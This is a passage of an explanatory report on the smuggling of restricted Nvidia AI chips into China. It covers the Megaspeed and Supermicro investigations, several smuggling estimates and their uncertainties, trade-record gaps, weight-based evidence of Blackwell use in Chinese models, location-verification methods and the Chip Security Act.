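Congress is continuing its own inquiry. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chair of the House committee on China said Huang was not credible. In the Senate, Pete Ricketts wants to subpoena members of Nvidia's board, and Scott said he would demand that the company preserve its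 records. The Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December, though Lutnick says he will.

### The American and Singaporean investigations

Agents at BIS were the first American investigators and spent months on the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed them that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this account from The New York Times.

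The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had instructed the agents to keep following the rules strictly in the case. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and is now running a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

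Warren described this as the administration muzzling its investigators. The known facts also fit a more ordinary explanation, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside while they build a criminal case. Whatever the reason, the delay is a problem because chips can be moved while an investigation is on hold.

The Justice Department says it is not investigating Nvidia. On 6 December the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said Nvidia was part of the Megaspeed case as the manufacturer but was not a target. Asked whether the department had evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, he answered "absolutely not" (ABC News, 2026, *Blanche*). He also said prosecutors would charge anyone at Nvidia, including Huang, if they learned of a crime (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

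The lack of evidence against Huang means less if nobody looked for it. President Trump had said in November that a "pretty good investigation" exonerated Huang. But three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had never formally investigated him, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang told senators he did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling. He added that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records.

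Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. The board relied on the White House's assurances and had not finished its own investigation. The company has delayed filing its quarterly results while it examines whether his relationship with Alice Huang led to any violation of US law.

Singapore police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law. A year later, the home affairs ministry said the investigation was continuing, but denied that Singapore had investigated Alice Huang over alleged links to Chinese intelligence.

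A Singaporean prosecution might not settle whether Megaspeed smuggled anything. Singapore's government says that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although it does act against fraud. A prosecution could depend on whether someone lied to a supplier about the buyer or the destination. Evidence of a lie about the destination could still help American investigators, because it would suggest that someone had planned to divert the chips.

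## Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) write in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, that chip companies often don't know where their products end up and that Chinese law reportedly limits what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers who traced American chips to Russia could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had captured, but nobody is removing servers from Chinese data centres for similar study. The public figures are therefore estimates that researchers have pieced together from indictments, news reports and customs records.

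The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calculated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggling would have supplemented legal imports and Chinese-made chips at the low end of that range, but supplied more computing power than both combined at the high end. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

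### Working up from the known cases

Epoch AI based its figure on two estimates. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left lawful channels, and the resale estimate starts with the people who sell them in China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. Together the cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, and divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

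The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on research into detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deliveries. The comparison is reasonable, but it could make the estimated detection rate too high, because BIS can't audit a buyer in Shenzhen the way a tax authority can audit any taxpayer. It could also make the rate too low, because a scheme that moves thousands of 130-kilogram servers has more witnesses than a false tax return.

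A simple illustration shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that 160,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The total would then be:

- at a detection rate of 80%: 160,000 ÷ 0.80 = 200,000
- at 25%: 160,000 ÷ 0.25 = 640,000
- at 10%: 160,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,600,000

The starting figure is invented but close to what Epoch AI's assumptions imply. Three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for unreliable reporting, Epoch AI's median discount, leaves 153,000.

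Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. In the illustration, a rate of 60% would imply a total of about 267,000 instead of 200,000. The discrepancy therefore mostly affects the low end of the estimate and makes little difference to the median.

Epoch AI estimated chip diversion with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

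### The weight of two allegations

Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases, and Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up 89% of the total, but no court has found that either set of chips went to China. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by assuming that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, but that possibly none of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did.

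Even so, assuming a detection rate of 25% means multiplying the number of chips in the known cases by four. Under the assumptions behind the 153,000 figure, this gives a total of about 610,000 chips. Excluding Megaspeed lowers the total to about 430,000, and excluding Supermicro as well lowers it to under 100,000.

Evidence about both cases has changed since April. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If Nvidia is right, Megaspeed should add almost nothing to the estimate. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

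Grunewald also describes a much larger allegation. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former owner, told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about 50% more than Epoch AI's 12 cases combined. It is unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's, and two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large number.

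The Supermicro allegation looks better supported. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm, and its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it is hard to see how most of the servers could have been running there.

### Working back from the sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling restricted American chips is not illegal in China, so many dealers advertise, and journalists can call them. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

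Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when less reporting was available. It generally assumed that each seller sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled up the result to account for companies that arrange their own smuggling instead of using these sellers. Its median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers.

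Rough midpoints for 2024 are 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips. If that is 82% of the trade, the total is about 146,000. This estimate is uncertain because the top of the range for sales per seller is nearly 60 times the bottom. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate, and several may be offering the same chips, since brokers often sell to other brokers.

The best evidence on the size of the market in 2025 comes from the Financial Times, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months. That period began in April, when the US government started requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and ended in July, when it relented. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the finding rested on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct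 knowledge of the deals. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million, which led Epoch AI to allow for sellers handling up to about 40,000 chips a year during the H20 ban.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming that just over half were B200s. Its own median estimate for the whole of 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 120,000 per quarter. The Financial Times figure is little more than a third of that average, even though it probably covers a busier quarter than most. Both figures could be right, since the newspaper could only count deals it had evidence for, but Epoch AI's estimate goes far beyond what anyone has observed.

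The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined range is narrower

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, which takes some of its quantities from indictments. The combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either original, with an upper bound about 5.5 times the lower, compared with nearly 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale.

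This happens because extreme draws tend to cancel out. The diversion estimate has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below 180,000, and the resale estimate has the same chance of falling below 230,000. If the draws are independent, both happen together only once in 400 times, so the average is rarely that low. Very high averages are rare for the same reason. Averaging also raises the median, because both estimates include a few very large draws. The combined median of 660,000 is therefore closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight.

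The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, but they rely partly on the same evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases are also in Epoch AI's list of resale cases. The Financial Times's account of the Chinese market repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and it covers the months in spring 2025 when prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how much these overlap. If journalists and prosecutors have overstated the trade, both estimates will be too high, and averaging them won't correct the error. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

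### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI's resale model follows an earlier one by Grunewald and Fist, who estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had thought there was an even chance that smugglers would take in more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. News reports of much larger deals were a main reason the researchers raised their estimate.

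Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, but the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The founder of a Chinese start-up had separately guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. The two numbers match, but one is a guess and the other depends on sellers' claims in advertisements.

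Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests that they were fairly plentiful. Epoch AI's cases are mixed. Chips sold for about 1.3 times the manufacturer's price in one deal and about double it in another.

The third estimate is a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It combines the CNAS figure for 2024 with ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025. The table gives all three estimates in the same unit, using Epoch AI's conversions.

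| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Cumulative | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | Cumulative | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

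Much of the disagreement is about which types of chip were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 216,000, a difference of 30%. In H100-equivalents the difference is 54%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were the faster Blackwells. ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100-equivalent. About a third of those were slower A100s, according to Epoch AI's reading of the CNAS model, so ChinaTalk's total should be nearer 415,000 H100-equivalents.

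All three intervals overlap substantially, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that its estimate is fragile. Its simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment, and news of the indictment alone raised that to 312,000. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, so it is unclear how much of the hardware works well in large clusters. A smuggled H100 may therefore be worth less to its owner than a legal one.

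### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on dealers or prosecutors. In September 2026 Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared what the two countries had recorded about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth of server exports to China. (Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's April study.)

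Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, especially since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips. The importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not enforce American export controls.

Malaysian officials have caught such shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, which the shipping documents listed as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia.

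Malaysia had enough servers to re-export. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan sent Malaysia $1.87 billion worth of computer systems in March 2025 alone, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. Many of those machines were for Malaysia's own new data centres.

Two countries' records of the same trade also often disagree for innocent reasons, frequently because goods travel through a third place. China generally attributes an import to the country where the goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. CFR's *China's customs BoP gap is not a customs problem* describes a similar effect in trade between the United States and China, where goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally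 pushed American import figures above China's export figures.

Malaysia also makes servers. TrendForce (2025) cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some Malaysian-made servers could lawfully go to China, including those without AI chips and, until April 2025, those with H20s. Customs categories for computers are broad, so two customs offices may classify the same machine differently.

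Small discrepancies, such as freight and insurance costs that only the importing country counts, would explain a difference of a few per cent, but one figure is six times the other. The remaining explanations are indirect routes, differences in classification and false declarations, perhaps in combination. If Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong or Singapore are too high by a similar amount, indirect trade is the likelier cause. The declared price per machine would also help identify the cause, because an eight-chip AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary one.

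If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, it would represent about 94,000 chips at about $34,000 each, the average for Megaspeed's imports. That is a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, so most of the chips in that estimate would have to have taken other routes. The 94,000 cannot be added to the known cases, because some chips may be counted in both.

Searches for individual shipments find far less smuggling. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. But C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so its count would miss shipments by smugglers who were careful to leave the chips out of the documents.

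### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concluded that four Chinese companies had used restricted Blackwell chips to create six recent models. The group, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found the evidence in the models' published weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output.

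The method depends on how software sets a model's weights at the start of training. It fills them with numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting value, called a seed. The chip splits this job among parallel workers, called threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. At 2,048 threads per unit, an H100 or H200 with 132 units uses 270,336 threads, and a B200 with 148 units uses 303,104 (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*).

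The threads take turns filling the weights. In a simplified version, the first thread fills position 1, then fills its next position after every other thread has filled one. Its second number therefore goes into position 270,337 on an H100 and position 303,105 on a B200. The same seed produces the same numbers on both chips, but in a different order.

Training then changes most of the weights, but a few hardly move, such as those for words absent from the training data. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout to find the one that best reproduced these nearly unchanged weights, then tested it on weights they had kept out of the search.

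With that many attempts, some combinations will seem to fit by chance. Unemployment Labs calculated that the best match produced by chance should score about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models scored between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the researchers reproduced two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips.

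DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released the six models from April 2026 onwards. Earlier models from the same companies match the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H800. So do the newest Alibaba and Tencent models that the researchers could read.

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same layout if someone sets it up in an unusual way. The researchers ruled this out for one DeepSeek model by comparing 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none. The researchers could not make this comparison for the other five models, but a company using AMD chips would have had to configure a whole cluster unusually for no obvious reason, and the MI300X is also restricted.

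The traces identify the chip that set the starting weights. A developer could do that on one machine and train on others, though this would be an odd way to work. A bigger limitation for measuring smuggling is that the traces don't show where the chip was. A B200 in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one in Shanghai, and at the time these companies could generally rent chips abroad legally.

There were plenty to rent. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents remotely, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single project in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance. By comparison, Unemployment Labs puts the five training runs behind the six models at roughly 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells altogether, with wide margins of error. (Two of the Moonshot models appear to share a run.)

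Even if all of those chips were smuggled, they would come to only about 15,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% to 3% of Epoch AI's median. The traces therefore can't be used to choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million. They do show that leading Chinese developers somehow obtained the newest chips.

Deciding whether those chips were smuggled requires evidence of where they were, and there is some for Moonshot. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

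Six anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek had used several thousand smuggled Blackwells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The sources said smugglers had first installed the chips in fake data centres abroad. The number is consistent with Unemployment Labs' estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 chips for DeepSeek's two newest models, but this doesn't show that the chips were smuggled, because DeepSeek would have needed just as many if it had rented them in Malaysia.

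## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Investigators in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are trying to locate particular chips, but often can't do so from the available evidence. Location verification is any technical method for checking a chip's location remotely. Researchers mostly favour timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Nvidia now plans to require some foreign customers to use location software, and Congress is close to passing a bill on location verification.

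### How a delay limits a distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also records how long the reply took.

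Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so only half the time counts towards the distance:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 0.0005 × 200,000 = 100 km.

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. The nearest Chinese territory is roughly 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so the chip can't be in China. It could still be in Qatar, Oman or southern Iran, and Iran is under a US embargo. The Iranian coast is little more than 200 km from Abu Dhabi, so the same server could rule out Iran only if the reply arrived in about 2 milliseconds.

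Ruling out China is harder for chips in Delhi, because western Tibet begins about 350 km from the city and the 600 km circle from a 6-millisecond reply crosses the border. Only a reply in less than about 3.5 milliseconds would rule China out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same general point about chips near the borders of restricted countries. The practical risk is smaller than the circle suggests, because the nearest part of Tibet is a thinly populated plateau where a large data centre would be hard to power. A 6-millisecond reply from Delhi would therefore be good but not conclusive evidence against smuggling.

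Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because messages can take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign its reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. These delays make a chip look further away than it is, so a slow reply does not show that anyone has moved it. The remedy is to put landmark servers close to the data centres, or to use several and see where their circles overlap.

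A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, which is the method's main strength. A chip in Shanghai, for example, can't answer a server in Abu Dhabi within 6 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than light does in fibre, at close to 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier could use that speed instead. A 6-millisecond reply would then mean the chip was at most 900 km away. But after trying this stricter limit with real network timings, IAPS concluded that chips in the right place might fail the check more than half the time.

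### What tests have found

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, a restricted chip that can already prove its identity with a signature. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia would only have to update the software built into its chips. It also cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

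Estimates of that accuracy differ. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km where there are many landmark servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). All of these are accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show reliably which of two neighbouring data centres a chip is in.

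The secret key is a weaker point than the timing. Someone who extracted it could put it in a machine near the landmark server, and that machine would answer on time while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that designers of commercial security hardware do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access, though extracting thousands of keys would take much more work than extracting one.

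### Satellites, network addresses and inspectors

Phones find their position from satellites, and many websites estimate a visitor's country from the network address. Neither method is suitable for checking a suspicious customer's data centre. The table compares both methods with timed replies and inspections, using figures mainly from IAPS.

| Method | Precision | How to defeat it | Main drawback |
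|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m | Broadcast false signals, for about $200 | Signals may not reach chips indoors |
| Network address | Often only a city or country | Route traffic through another country | The owner controls what the verifier sees |
| Timed reply | About 10–1,000 km | Copy the chip's key to a machine elsewhere | Needs nearby servers and a chip that is online |
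| On-site inspection | The exact building | Show replicas or false labels | Expensive, and needs access to the site |

Even if a chip reports its own satellite position to within 3 metres, the report is of little use because a smuggler can easily falsify it.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate timed replies and on-site inspections as highly effective. They give the same rating to a simpler method, where the exporter asks a customer at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips. They rate remote video inspections as medium, because an owner could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI, and checks of export documents as low. They suggest using timed replies continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

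Remote checks and physical inspections make up for each other's weaknesses. The replicas in the Supermicro case could not have signed a challenge, and an inspector can look for chips that can't answer one because they have never been switched on.

### Who is using the chip, and why a chip goes silent

A reply shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is renting it or whether the data centre has a hidden Chinese owner. An inspector's count of servers can't show those things either.

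Location checks also can't track a chip that stops responding. The chip might have broken, its owner might have disconnected it for security, or it might be in China. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a missing response is still useful, because investigators could ignore the chips that keep responding and look for the others. That works if few chips that haven't been smuggled stop responding. If 5% of a million chips were offline for ordinary reasons, BIS would have 50,000 to investigate.

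Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks also fail during shipping and storage, when chips are switched off. Smugglers allegedly took the Supermicro servers at this stage, so the servers might never have replied to a check. Checks would have helped only if the seller had set a deadline for the servers to come online and stopped further sales when they missed it. This might have worked in the Supermicro case, because the alleged scheme depended on repeat orders.

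### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia has its own software, called Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the company announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several sites, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May 2026. The free service shows operators where their chips are, monitors the chips' condition and checks whether anyone has altered their software.

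On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

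The software collects data from the servers and measures how long messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show BIS auditors where their chips are. Nvidia says signed reports work only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. The strongest part of the check would then not cover H100s and H200s, which feature in most of the smuggling cases, even though researchers have shown that an H100 can sign a challenge.

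Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The 100,000 chips are fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. The larger problem is that operators run the software themselves. A company that has secretly sold half its servers can install Fleet Intelligence on the other half and look compliant, unless Nvidia compares the results with a list of everything the company received.

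The requirement gives Nvidia some leverage, because a customer that wants more chips has a reason to account for its last order. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server maker International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if that helped its Malaysian customers get approval.

### Hardware that would enforce the rules

*5G CATS* (2026) notes that both timed replies and Nvidia's software only report a chip's location, leaving any response to an exporter, a regulator or an inspector. It proposes extra hardware that would check the chip's location over a mobile network and act if the chip were somewhere forbidden.

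CNAS describes two other ways of building export terms into hardware. One limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could run existing models on small groups of chips, but could not easily connect thousands of them to train a large new model. The other, offline licensing, lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence, so a smuggled chip would lose most of its value within months.

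Either mechanism would do more against smuggling than a location report, but a mistake would also do more harm. A fault in a licensing system could shut down a hospital's servers, and an attacker who took control of the system could do so deliberately. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. The chip had a built-in way for officials to read private data. CNAS recommends starting with country-level location checks and doing more research on the other mechanisms.

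### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The text has changed several times.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring location verification on advanced chips sold abroad. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave it a year and called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time. It also required companies with an export licence or other authorisation to notify the department about diversion. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says Cotton's version would require a report if a chip was found outside the location named in the licence, or if someone had tampered with it. The department would also study stronger measures for later use.

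The August 2025 wording would have applied the location requirement to chips exported to any foreign country, including those sold to Indian companies, which generally need no licence. Only companies holding a licence or another authorisation would have had to notify BIS of missing chips. A seller to India that needed neither might therefore have had to supply chips that BIS could locate, without having to report when one went missing.

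Later drafts gave companies more choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says they could rely on inspections of their facilities, written declarations or timed replies. This flexibility would help a secure data centre with no internet connection. It could also weaken the law considerably, because most of the known schemes allegedly relied on false declarations.

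### How far the bill has got

Accounts of the bill's progress in March 2026 conflict. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote on the same day. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, lists nothing after May 2025, apparently because nobody has updated it. The recorded count is the best evidence, and it means the bill had cleared one committee by the end of March but the full House had not voted on it.

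It was in much the same position in June, when *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that the House was still reviewing it and the Senate version was in its first stages. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before opening Huang's hearing.

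The House's final version of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December 2026 the Act was not law, but Congress was on course to pass the bill within days.

### Arguments over the bill

The bill has 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers, according to Legis1. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", and Huizenga says the bill follows recommendations in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Some companies have signed a letter supporting it.

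The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software suggest that basic checks are possible.

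Nvidia publicly objected on security grounds, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in response that the bill rules out any requirement for mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. That addresses kill switches but not the ordinary risk that new software contains a flaw, although a timed reply needs little code beyond what many chips already have.

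On privacy, Burga correctly argues that a timed reply reveals only an area tens to hundreds of miles wide and nothing about the work the chip is doing. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects more, including data on the condition of the chips, and a foreign operator might reasonably worry about an American company holding that information. The bill does not require operators to use Nvidia's software.

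IAPS estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of two or three AI servers. The estimate covers landmark servers and their upkeep, but not the staff who would investigate chips that do not respond. Rudometkin is concerned about delay, saying that honest customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, mainly because of the November 2026 licensing rules.

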